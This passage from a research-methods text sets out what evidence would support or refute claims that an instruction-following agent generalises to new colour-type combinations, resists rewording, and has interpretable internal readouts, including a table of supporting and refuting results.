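The test set can also support a claim of interpretability. If the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, someone who sees only the room and the instruction can predict the touched object in those runs by assuming success. An internal readout, such as a probe, is therefore useful mainly if it predicts the object in the other 10%, or about 144 of the 1,440 runs with normal instructions. Editing the information that the readout uses should also redirect the agent.

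| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| General: the agent can follow new combinations of familiar colours and types | High paired success on the six held-out goals, close to that on the matched controls, whether the instructions differ in colour or type; several trained agents if the claim is about the method | High paired success on the controls but a large drop on the held-out goals |
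| Robust: rewording does not disrupt the agent | Success before and after rewording in nearly all layouts, with high paired success under both wordings | Many failures after rewording in layouts where the agent reliably succeeds with the original wording |
| Interpretable: a readout shows which object the agent is pursuing | Better predictions than from the room and instruction alone, including in failed runs, and edits that redirect the agent more often than random edits | In failed runs, the readout usually names the object in the instruction while the agent goes to another |
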